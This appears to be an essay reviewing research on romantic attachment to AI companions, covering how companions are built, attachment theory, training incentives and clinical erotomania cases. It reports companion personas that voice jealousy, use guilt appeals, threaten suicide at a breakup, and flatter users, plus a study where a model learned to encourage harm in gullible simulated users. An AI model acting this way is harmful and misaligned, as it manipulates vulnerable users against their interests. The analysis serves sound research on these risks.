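# Romantic attachment to AI companions as a safety problem: clinical cases, stalking research, trials and measurement

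## What an AI companion is and what it means to be attached to one

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship or romance. Companies sell some chatbots, such as Replika, for this purpose. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* explains that Replika users pick the kind of relationship they want, and that some kinds, such as partner or spouse, cost extra. Other people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in much the same way. Either way, the user is talking to a persona, a character that the underlying model plays, with a name, a voice, memories, habits and often stated feelings. Some users fall in love with the persona, and some personas tell users that they love them back.

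Many of these users value the bond and can say why. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) interviewed 16 young adults with current or former AI partners. Most thought the relationship had done them good, though some also compared it to a drug. These mixed accounts raise three questions. When does a companion's behaviour contribute to harm, and when is the companion only present while someone comes to harm for other reasons? Which choices in a persona's design affect the risk? And how could anyone measure that risk, either in a model before release or in a product already in use?

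### How a companion is built

An AI companion runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for someone who feels close to a companion. The network computes only when it receives input. For each reply, it processes the available conversation afresh, along with anything else the surrounding software supplies. A remark from ten turns ago affects the reply because it is still in the text, and the conversation does not change the network. This happens so fast that the user experiences one continuous exchange.

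The network's general manner comes from two rounds of training. In the first, pretraining, it learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a passage plausibly. In the second, people compare candidate replies, a separate "reward" model learns to imitate their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that score well. Much of a companion's warmth comes from this second round, as does sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter and validate the user. Sharma and others (2024), cited by Fabes and colleagues, found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined. Both the human raters and the reward models sometimes rated a well-written reply that confirmed the user's belief above an accurate one. Grohol (2026) adds in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* that sycophancy is strongest when the user signals confidence or emotional investment,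 which people in love tend to do.

The persona is mostly text. A developer writes a prompt, and the system feeds it to the model along with the conversation. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, prints one such prompt in full. The prompt describes a "warm, witty AI companion", tells the model to be open and even funny about being an AI, lists things the companion cannot do (book flights, send messages), and forbids emoji and lists because a synthetic voice will speak every word. Another prompt could give the character a childhood and a past heartbreak. Scientific American describes similar companions in some apps, which come with family backgrounds or claim to have anxiety or depression. Users can often write a backstory themselves, and some apps let them shape the companion's looks, traits and voice for $10 to $20 a month. Fabes and colleagues point out that a companion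 with no name and one with an elaborate history are the same network if they run on the same model.

A language model has no access to last week's conversation unless something puts it back into the model's input, so a companion needs a memory store. Lita, an experimental companion that ran on the messaging service Slack for about a month, kept the last 20 turns of conversation and up to 100 facts about each user, according to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026). The system in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) waits until the user has gone quiet, then extracts lasting memories and a personality profile from the session and merges them with the old ones. When the user comes back, the software retrieves whatever looks relevant and adds it to the model's input, which is probably how a companion can ask about a job interview the user mentioned in an earlier session.

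The model also cannot start a conversation. When a companion writes first, a timer or some other trigger outside the model has prompted it for a message. Lita's software ran a check every three minutes in which it picked a trigger, had the model draft a thought, and passed the draft to a second model call with instructions to block it when in doubt. *Deco* (2026) describes a companion with a simulated inner life, whose moods (such as "Feeling Tired") shift with interaction and fade with time. Users set how often it writes first, and its designers allowed only positive or neutral moods into these messages so that it would not nag. Replika's messages differ from these, though the machinery behind them need not differ much. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded the app, it messaged her to say it missed her and offered a selfie.

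Most apps add a picture or an animated avatar, and many add a voice, which can have a surprisingly strong effect on users. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people who had close relationships with a companion on Replika or ChatGPT. One woman described reacting physically when her companion's voice sounded distressed or hurt.

Fabes and colleagues conclude that nobody on the other side is waiting for the user or missing them. This is true between messages, because the model is not computing anything about the user then. The engineering alone does not settle whether a model experiences anything while it computes a reply, but the risk to the user does not depend on the answer.

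### Dedicated apps and converted assistants

Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid are dedicated companion apps. Character.AI hosts a vast number of user-made characters, while the other three offer a companion to keep and customise. Fabes and colleagues reserve the term "AI companion" for systems designed mainly for companionship, because such products are built from the start to serve the relationship. But this definition excludes many of the romantic relationships people form with AI. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had found their partner in a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok).

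Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, saw the same thing on a larger scale. They analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The partner's platform was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of the posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika's users have their own forum, so these figures are a poor guide to market share, but they do show that people form romantic relationships with products that were not designed for romance. These relationships were often unplanned. About 10% of the sample described one that grew out of practical use of the tool, compared with 6.5% who had gone looking for one.

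People who turn a general assistant into a companion write the persona themselves. One forum member advised others to have the AI describe its own style in detail, save the description and paste it back into the settings whenever the character drifted. Another planned a document telling the companion to draw random numbers for her mood, her health and how well she had slept, so that she would vary from day to day. In these cases the company has no persona file to inspect, because the character is defined by the user's own instructions and chat history.

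### Attachment, and how it differs from a parasocial bond

Attachment is a technical term in psychology. John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers, and in 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended it to adult romance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists the usual four markers. The person tries to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffers when the figure is gone (separation distress), turns to the figure for comfort when upset (safe haven), and draws enough security from the relationship to go out and do other things (secure base).

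De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. In one set of surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. He concedes that the evidence is weakest for the secure base. A few studies find some benefit to the rest of users' lives, but they rarely compare it with the benefit of other kinds of support.

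Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, would not accept the word "attachment" on that evidence. They draw on Mary Ainsworth, Bowlby's collaborator, who treated attachment as one kind of "affectional bond". An affectional bond is lasting and emotionally important, is directed at one irreplaceable figure, and brings a wish for contact and distress at involuntary separation. It is an attachment only if the person also finds security in the figure and uses that security as a base for exploring. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no human–robot relationship yet meets this standard. They also reject hours of use as a measure of a bond. To show that someone prefers a particular partner, a researcher has to offer that person an alternative.

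They write mainly about robots, but their criteria also apply to AI companions, and the limited evidence on the secure base supports their view. But the lesser bond is enough to raise questions of harm, because a person with that bond already sees its object as irreplaceable and feels pain at losing it. Most research on companions uses "attachment" in this looser sense. Romantic attachment is then a user's love or desire for a particular AI persona, with a wish to stay close to it and distress at losing it.

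The other borrowed term is "parasocial relationship", a one-sided bond that a person forms with someone who does not know they exist. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how audiences responded to radio and television performers. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to the nightly news anchor, misses the anchor on vacation days and may grieve when the anchor retires. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, attributes the one-sidedness to the channel, which shows the performer to the viewer but doesn't carry the viewer's reactions back.

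A chatbot receives the user's reactions and responds to that user in particular. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) notes that the two also accumulate a shared history. A Replika user is therefore right to believe that her companion is speaking to her personally, as a newsreader's fan would not be. De Freitas adds that a companion, unlike a celebrity on a screen, can express needs to the user, who may then feel responsible for it as well as comforted by it. The relationship remains one-sided in that the user can lose sleep, money or a marriage over it, while nothing comparable can happen to the persona.

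### Four states

"In love with a chatbot" covers conditions that have very little in common. Four invented users may help to keep them apart.

Marta is enjoying a romantic fiction. Most evenings she plays out a serial on Character.AI in which a crime boss falls for her, and when the plot drags she rewrites it. Her feelings during a scene are real in the way a reader's are. Philosophers who treat chatbots as fictional characters would describe her attitude as make-believe. Chen and Hiniker's participants set up romances with a goddess, a professor and a cartoon character, among others.

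Owen, a widower, loves "Iris", a ChatGPT persona he has talked to every night for a year. He knows that Iris is software and can explain fairly accurately what a language model is. He also has lunch with his brother on Sundays. People like Owen appear throughout the interview research. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users grieved, but the researcher Jaime Banks found that they did not believe the chatbot had been a person. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people about virtual bonds that they experienced as authentic. Knowing how a companion works does not seem to weaken the attachment. One member of the Reddit forum regularly asked the companion about its code and reported loving it more for the answers. Owen's attachment is not quite make-believe either. Some of de Ruiter's interviewees felt guilty about neglecting their companion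 or pushing it too far, and people seldom feel that kind of guilt toward a fictional character.

Dana's dependence on her companion harms her, though she understands the companion as well as Owen does. She has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it within days, she no longer answers her friends, and she is failing her course. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviews 51 papers that use "attachment", "reliance" and "dependence" as if they were points on one scale. Yan reserves "dependence" for impaired control or damage to the person's life. By that definition, long hours alone do not show dependence, and Owen's nightly talks do not count as dependence.

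Felix has a delusion. He is certain that his companion is a woman whom the company keeps captive, and that she sends him messages through advertisements. When the persona tells him that it is a program, he concludes that someone is forcing her to say so. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A mistaken belief is not necessarily a delusion, and *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* points out that healthy people form beliefs against the evidence all the time. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. These remarks may express hope or religious belief, and they don't show how the speakers would respond to a reason for doubt. Users who suspect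 that language models have some kind of feelings are not deluded for that reason alone.

*Playing with the dials of belief* uses the term "AI-associated delusions" for fixed false beliefs that emerge or strengthen in long exchanges with a chatbot. It judges them presumably infrequent, though nobody has done the surveys needed to establish how common they are. *Characterizing the spiral* summarises a typology in which the chatbot can trigger a new delusion, amplify an old one, help to write its story, or be its subject. Felix's companion is certainly the subject of his delusion and may play other roles too. His belief also resembles erotomania, the delusion that another person is in love with oneself, although the match is not exact.

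Dana and Felix, but not Marta and Owen, have what one can call harmful attachment: romantic attachment that comes with lasting distress, loss of functioning or human contact, delusional conviction, or danger to someone. The four cases do not form a single scale, because Marta, Owen and Felix differ in what they believe, while Dana differs from Owen only in how the relationship affects her life. Yan likewise treats control over use as a separate dimension from what people use the chatbot for. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, includes users who missed real engagements to spend more time in the story and some who had lost interest in everything else, though none of them showed signs of believing the characters were real.

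People's views of a companion can also shift. De Ruiter's interviewees switched between treating the companion as a someone and as a something, occasionally within a sentence. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a man of 23 who doubted that his Replika was alive still hesitated to delete it because that would feel like "killing it". A single message is therefore a poor guide to the state of the person who typed it. Any of the four might write "I love you, please don't leave me", but Marta would write it as part of the story.

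## The argument that romantic attachment is a safety problem of its own

An AI companion can also say, "I love you, please don't leave me." The case for treating romantic attachment as a safety problem begins with the reasons a model might produce that sentence. None of these reasons requires anyone at the company to have planned it.

### Why training might favour affection

Preference training judges short exchanges, and the rater who picks the better reply never learns how the user was doing six months later. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such training does to a behaviour that raters happen to like. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) Let g be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, let r be the reward model's score for the reply, and let β stand for how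 hard training pushes towards high scores. When the push is gentle, the frequency of the behaviour changes by about

β × Cov(g, r),

where the covariance runs over the replies the model would have given before this training. In other words, the behaviour spreads if replies that show it score higher on average than replies that don't. If the earlier model never showed it, the covariance is zero, so training of this kind amplifies habits that already exist.

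Shapira and colleagues tested their account on agreement with users' false beliefs. The formula holds for any behaviour, including telling the user "I missed you", but it doesn't show whether raters prefer replies that include those words.

Companies can also train models on users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this may have made the model more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. An earlier company statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According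 to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that one candidate version had stood out in trials because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

At least one companion app, Chai, has selected replies directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it at all. A second model was trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would answer. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. If users answer declarations of love more often than small talk, this procedure will select declarations of love, even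 though it doesn't score replies for romantic content.

An average improvement can also hide harm to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval from simulated users. Some of these users had profiles that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from context and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found the model no worse than before. The users were simulated and none of the scenarios involved romance, so the study is evidence about the incentive rather than about companions. People in love with a persona could still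 plausibly be among the few users a model learns to treat this way.

### From a pleasing reply to a bond

Disclosure helps turn pleasing replies into a relationship. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies a standard model of intimacy from relationship science, in which closeness grows when one person reveals something and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A chatbot can supply such responses. In a three-week experiment reviewed in the paper, a chatbot's disclosures about itself led people to disclose more and to see the relationship as more intimate. A chatbot with memory can also bring up what users have disclosed, which they may take as a sign of care.

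The company gains if the user stays. Smith and colleagues note that Microsoft judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of turns in a session, and that the average rose from five to 23 over six generations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika shows the user's companion behind its subscription screens and has it react happily to purchases. Longer conversations don't necessarily bring more profit, because the company pays for the computing time behind every reply, and a flat-fee subscriber who talks all night may be less profitable than one who talks briefly. The company makes its money from renewals and upgrades, and a bond that makes leaving painful encourages both. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that companies should answer for attachment as a foreseeable result of optimising for warmth and engagement, whatever they intended.

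*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls the general pattern "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean. In the social version, the system uses relational cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues add that a relationship changes what the user wants and how she judges. If she has been in love with the system for six months, it has partly shaped the rating she gives it.

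### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of how such a bond could end in illness. A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In this account, the user tends to see minds in things that talk, to prefer evidence that fits what she already believes (confirmation bias), and to reason towards comforting conclusions. The chatbot is sycophantic, is designed to seem human, and readily plays whatever character the conversation implies. It also sounds confident whether or not it is right.

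In a romantic attachment, the loop might start when a user writes that her companion understands her better than anyone. The model continues the conversation as a character who does understand her. The user remembers the tender replies and forgives the scripted ones, and her next message assumes the bond is real. The model's next reply is based partly on that message, so the character becomes more devoted. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, report an exchange of this kind. A woman asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, right away, and she concluded that he probably really did love her.

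Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop with paranoia. They had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, while another played a chatbot instructed to do anything from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid next message from the other (coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot). This shows that two language models can make each other's messages more paranoid, at least when some are instructed to reinforce paranoia. The simulation provides little evidence about how a person would respond, and Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

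Two findings count against a simple version of the loop. First, most people who try a companion seem to lose interest. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, new Replika users spent about 20 minutes on the app on the first day and about ten minutes a day from the third day on. People who seek companions out may behave differently, but some of them also report losing interest. Second, Dohnány and colleagues mention a study in which people changed their answers to general-knowledge questions more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. If that holds for beliefs about one's own life, trust in the machine's knowledge may explain much of what the theory attributes to affection.

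### Is it just sycophancy, compulsion or delusion?

Sycophancy is the most closely related safety problem, and OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns raised by its April update. But some of the most worrying companion behaviour contradicts the user. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept replying that he doubted it. Another's companion told her she looked like an idiot and ordered her to change her dress before a party. Shapira and colleagues propose to correct sycophancy by penalising agreement, which would not discourage what either companion said. It also would not penalise an unprompted "I love you", because the user has said nothing for the model to agree with.

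Compulsive use is harder to set apart. Vasiliu (2026) observes in a review of the field, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, that gaming disorder centres on achievement and competition, and that social media offer unpredictable feedback from many people, whereas a chatbot offers immediate validation in private. These differences make a chatbot an unusual object of compulsion, but it could still be one. De Freitas identifies a better candidate for a separate mechanism, which he calls caregiving-system capture. Someone who leaves a companion that claims to be lonely gives up a pleasure, as they would by quitting a game, but also abandons a character that seems to need them, and the guilt can keep them there after the pleasure has gone.

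Vasiliu's review describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two sisterly characters and ruled out love as a theme, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Because he gave up the romance but kept using the chatbot, his improvement could mean that the romance was the problem. But he may also have spent less time chatting, and one patient's improvement over ten days could have many causes.

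Most of the loop would sustain a delusion about spies as well as one about love. The two differ in the evidence available. Someone who thinks his colleagues are plotting against him can in principle check with them, even if it helps little, but someone who wonders whether her companion loves her can ask only the companion, which may well say yes.

Whether "I love you" is false when a model produces it depends partly on unsettled questions about machine minds. "I've missed you" is false regardless, because the model computes nothing between messages. But false statements don't always deceive. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study recommended a restaurant, claiming to have eaten there on a business trip. The user knew this was made up and felt less lonely anyway. False statements become dangerous when the user is no longer sure which statements are part of the fiction.

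### What romance adds

A romantic companion can treat a user's human partner as a rival. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants mentioned her boyfriend, her companion asked why she had another man, and she began calling the boyfriend her best friend instead. While she was visiting him, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and suggesting that it could be better. A tutor persona would have no reason to act this way. But not all of these relationships are exclusive, as the man with five virtual lovers shows. Pang and colleagues recorded both people who thought that human and AI romance could not coexist and people for whom the two went together well.

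An AI companion can also disappear, because the company can alter it and the user can delete it. One companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, which scared her even though she knew it was not a real person. Kirk and colleagues connect this with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. An attached user can resist these changes even if the model makes no threats or plans. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, even people who said a companion had harmed them generally hesitated to delete it.

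Romantic attachment gives the user a motive to defend the relationship. If she admits that her companion has misled her, she may lose a partner, a risk she wouldn't face with a spreadsheet program. Users may also keep the relationship secret, as some Replika users told researchers they did, so nobody else can raise doubts. This is probably the best reason to expect romance to make the feedback loop worse, but it is largely untested.

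Friendship with an AI companion can also produce grief, guilt and secrecy. Only jealousy, sexual pressure and declarations of love belong mainly to romance, so emotional attachment to a persona fits the description of a "distinct" safety problem better than romance alone does.

### The case against

Smith and colleagues regard these bonds as real. Their field defines a close relationship as one with strong, varied, frequent and lasting influence, and chatbots partly meet these criteria. They can relieve loneliness for a while, give emotional support and let people explore an identity they would hesitate to reveal to another person. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) adds personal growth to the possible benefits, and De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to keep them from suicide. But Smith and colleagues argue that these relationships lack mutuality. A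 chatbot makes only superficial requests, so the user never learns to compromise or make sacrifices for it. Chen and Hiniker's participants might have wanted fewer requests, but the two accounts are compatible, since a persona can demand constant reassurance without needing it.

In the evidence Smith and colleagues review, the outcome depends on the user and what they use the companion for. Users may do well if they practise difficult conversations with it, but may not if they use it to avoid people. If so, a general warning about romantic attachment would alarm many people who are in no danger.

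Adults are also entitled to form unwise romantic attachments. Kirk and colleagues take autonomy seriously and concede that it is hard in practice to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. Respect for autonomy is a good reason not to forbid people to have AI partners, but it is a poor defence of a persona that begs them to stay, because autonomy includes the freedom to leave. De Freitas similarly would keep consistent availability and empathy but remove guilt appeals and simulated distress when users say goodbye.

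The charge of stigma is harder to answer. Few psychiatrists would worry about someone who spent two hours a night on the phone to a girlfriend abroad, and Vasiliu warns against treating adaptive behaviour as pathology. In *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Frances and Noorily accuse the industry of exploiting lonely people, but even they say that dismissing these relationships is unhelpful. Judging a relationship by its consequences avoids treating the choice of partner as a symptom, but disapproval can also cause harm. A user who hides her companion from her friends may become isolated through shame, and one who grieves after an update is suffering because of a decision the company made. An assessor who saw only the distress could wrongly attribute it to the attachment in both cases.

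### What would settle it

The cleanest test would be to give people the same model, with the same memory and warmth, and vary only whether the persona claims to be in love with them. If the romantic version left more people distressed or withdrawn after equal hours of use, romance itself would be adding to the harm. Trials have already compared models that seek a relationship to different degrees, but that is a broader contrast. Researchers would also have to plan how to end such a trial, since Smith and colleagues point out that participants may grieve when they lose access.

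Two further predictions come from De Freitas. Guilt appeals should keep users engaged longer when an experiment has made those users more attached. A sense of responsibility for the companion should also explain some of users' withdrawal from other people, even after researchers control for how much comfort they seek from it. If a model still produced harmful attachment at the same rate after training had removed its sycophancy, that would also be evidence that attachment is a distinct problem.

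Romantic attachment would look like a familiar problem if hours of use and earlier loneliness or depression predicted harm equally well whether or not the user was in love, or if fixing sycophancy also fixed the rest of the problem. Counts of harm among attached users can't show whether either is true. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that, of the signs of emotional over-reliance, treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided most often with "relational harm", 27 times. Most of this harm was the user's own negative emotions, dependency or distress, and the study found only one divorce. The count could mean that the bond causes distress, that distressed people form the bond, or simply that this sign is the most common one.

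## Clinical cases of erotomania and how far they fit an AI partner

Felix, the invented user who thinks a company is holding his companion captive, is certain that she loves him. Psychiatrists call this delusion erotomania when it is about another person. They developed the diagnosis for patients whose supposed lovers had usually shown no interest. An AI companion may say it loves the user every night, so the diagnosis does not obviously apply to users like Felix.

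### The other person loved first

Physicians of the early eighteenth century thought erotomania was an illness caused by unrequited love, according to Alotti, Osvath and colleagues (2024) in *Induced erotomania by online romance fraud*. The French psychiatrist Gatian de Clérambault described the modern syndrome in 1921, and in his account the patient's own love hardly matters. As Valadas and Bravo (2020) summarise it in *De Clérambault’s syndrome revisited*, the patient, usually a woman, is certain that a man fell in love with her first, made the first advances and loves her more than she loves him. She may not love him at all. She has barely met him, and he is out of reach because he is famous, brilliant, of higher rank or married. If he is married, she considers the marriage invalid. She also believes he cannot be happy without her.

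The man's behaviour contradicts all this, so the patient decides that something prevents him from approaching her, and she takes his rejections as further signs of love. This reinterpretation is the only component that must always be present. De Clérambault also described three successive stages: hope, resentment and grudge. The patient waits for the man to declare his love openly and pursues him until she feels humiliated. She may then come to hate him and accuse him of wronging her, and the delusion of love may turn into one of persecution. De Clérambault conceded that few patients show every feature at once.

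Later psychiatrists turned the description into checklists. Valadas and Bravo reproduce one that Ellis and Mellsop published in 1985 for the pure form of the disorder:

- The patient has a delusional conviction of being in amorous communication with another person.
- That person is of much higher rank.
- The other person fell in love first.
- The other person made the first advances.
- The onset is sudden.
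- The object of the delusion stays the same.
- The patient has an explanation for the loved one's paradoxical behaviour.
- The course is chronic.
- There are no hallucinations.

Taylor and colleagues proposed a similar list in 1983, which also requires that the patient has had very little contact with the man, that she believes he watches over or follows her, and that she remains chaste. They saw some grounds for treating erotomania as a separate disorder, while Ellis and Mellsop saw none. Current manuals list it as a subtype of delusional disorder, and the DSM requires the delusion to have lasted at least a month.

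Primary, or "pure", erotomania occurs without any other illness that could explain it. Secondary erotomania accompanies another condition, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or dementia. *Erotomania in Alzheimer's Dementia* (Odeyemi, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. The secondary form tends to begin gradually, and the patient may replace one beloved with another. According to *An Epileptic Girl With Erotomania Using Carbamazepine*, each episode of recurrent erotomania lasts weeks to months, while the fixed kind lasts several years.

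Nobody knows how common erotomania is, and estimates vary even for delusional disorder as a whole. Alotti and colleagues give about 15 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while *Same Gender Erotomania* (Jamaluddin, 2021) gives 1 to 3. *I tweet, therefore I am* (Yang and Crespi, 2025) gives a ratio of about 3 women to 1 man for erotomania, but Alotti and colleagues give the same ratio for delusional disorder in general. In forensic samples, which consist of patients seen by psychiatrists because of an offence, most patients are men. Erotomania can also go unnoticed for years until the patient starts pursuing someone, so the patients in the literature are probably unrepresentative.

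Psychiatrists usually treat erotomania with an antipsychotic, most often risperidone at less than 6 mg a day. Alotti and colleagues call for controlled trials. The literature they review describes the pure form as chronic with a poor outlook, but also as more responsive to antipsychotics than other psychotic disorders. Individual psychotherapy seems to do little, though work with the family may help. Some evidence suggests that separating the patient from the beloved works best, and Valadas and Bravo mention that this can happen through a stay in hospital or even prison.

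### Five patients

Valadas and Bravo's own patient, Mr X, was a 55-year-old man who had always lived with his parents in a Portuguese village. At 51 he became certain, from her looks and gestures, that Mrs A, a married customer at the coffee house he went to, loved him. He sent her text messages and followed her around the village until she confronted and hit him. He blamed her rejection on Mrs B, who owned the coffee house, deciding that she was also in love with him and had turned Mrs A against him out of jealousy. As evidence, he cited an evening when Mrs B had closed her door early, which he thought she did to keep him out.

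Four years later, soon after his mother had moved to a nursing home, he turned to Mrs C. He asked her out at her workplace, and when she declined, he concluded that she was ashamed to admit her love in front of her co-workers. He then developed insomnia and anxiety, which he blamed on her witchcraft, and threatened her with a knife. He was treated in hospital with risperidone and diazepam and stopped believing in the witchcraft within four days. He still believes, though less intensely, that all three women love him. He meets most of Ellis and Mellsop's criteria, but the object of his delusion changed, his illness came in episodes, and nobody could establish whether it had begun suddenly.

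*Delusional Disorder, Erotomanic Type, Exacerbated by Social Media Use* (Faden, Levin and colleagues, 2017) describes Mr L, a 24-year-old American student who pursued a fellow student through Twitter, changing his username each time he contacted her again. The college suspended him, and the police found him on its grounds despite a no-contact order. He believed that several women were interested in him, including the associate dean who was reviewing the complaints. He improved little after two weeks on 4 mg of risperidone. The hospital transferred him after learning that he had been calling both the student and the dean, and his doctors then lost track of him. Faden and colleagues present this as the first identified case of social media triggering or worsening delusional disorder. Their report clearly shows that Twitter made it much easier for him to watch and contact her, but it offers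 much less evidence that Twitter strengthened his belief.

Jamaluddin's two patients became fixated on a female psychiatrist. One had a single hour-long consultation at 18, for weakness in her limbs after a fall. She told the psychiatrist that she did not feel loved at home, and afterwards she believed something romantic had happened between them. She made collages from the psychiatrist's Facebook photographs, opened accounts in her name and contacted her every week from more than ten phone numbers. Now 28 and on monthly antipsychotic injections, she no longer approaches the psychiatrist but is still sure that the psychiatrist loves her. The other patient, a divorced woman of 42, already had schizophrenia. She compared the psychiatrist to a god and was convinced they would be together once the psychiatrist was reborn as a man. Injections relieved this delusion and her other symptoms, but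 they returned when she stopped treatment.

These two patients are relevant to AI because a psychiatrist's job includes sympathetic attention to private troubles, and an hour of it was enough to trigger erotomania in one of them. An AI companion can give similar attention for hours a day, and it may add endearments that a psychiatrist would not use.

The fifth patient did receive declarations of love. Alotti and colleagues describe a 70-year-old retired cook in Hungary whose husband had given her a smartphone. She posted admiring comments on profiles that used the picture of a world-famous musician in his thirties. Someone replied with praise, and the messages grew more intimate. She dieted and began wearing make-up. A "secretary" telephoned to arrange a call, and during it the supposed musician told her he loved her. The fraudster then asked her for money. Her husband went to the police,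 and the profiles vanished, but the fraudster returned under a new one. She accused her husband of obstructing the relationship and took an overdose when he did not respond to her threats of suicide.

Her doctors diagnosed delusional disorder of the erotomanic type, along with mild cognitive impairment and a mood disorder linked to disease in the small blood vessels of her brain. When the doctor and psychologist first confronted her with the facts, she held on to the belief. They then built trust with her, talked about her marriage and her disappointment, and gradually introduced doubts. She was also taking risperidone. After four weeks, she partly accepted that she had been defrauded.

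### What the cases can establish

A case report can show that something happens and can preserve the order of events and the patient's reasoning, which a survey would lose, but it cannot show how often it happens. Alotti and colleagues saw three patients with erotomania after romance fraud, but only one agreed to publication. Journals also favour novelty, and claims of novelty are not always reliable. Jamaluddin presents her patients as the first published case of same-gender erotomania, but her literature search went back only to 2019, and Valadas and Bravo had already mentioned earlier reports.

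Causes are just as hard to establish. The retired cook was targeted by a fraudster and had a failing marriage, depression and early cognitive decline, any of which may have been decisive. Mr X received medication and was separated from Mrs C at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two helped him recover from his belief in witchcraft.

Pooling the cases does not remove these problems. Yang and Crespi searched for every paper on social media and erotomania and found five papers, which described seven patients, five of them women. In four of the papers, patients tended to find hidden messages in what the beloved posted online. Yang and Crespi conclude that social media may help to generate or sustain such delusions in people with psychotic traits. A simpler explanation also fits: people with erotomania look for hidden messages wherever they can find the beloved, which is now often online.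 Yang and Crespi also expect erotomania to become more common as courtship moves online, but data from seven patients cannot be used to test that prediction.

### Has anyone diagnosed it with an AI?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case report that diagnoses erotomania with an AI as its object. Clinicians have described psychosis in chatbot users, but with other themes. The patient in *You're Not Crazy* believed she was in contact with her dead brother, and the patient in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) believed they were receiving coded messages about a mission. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania followed substance use. A closer case appears in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), where a chatbot had falsely told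 a 13-year-old girl that someone she liked returned her feelings. But that person was human, and the girl also had grandiose delusions and heard voices.

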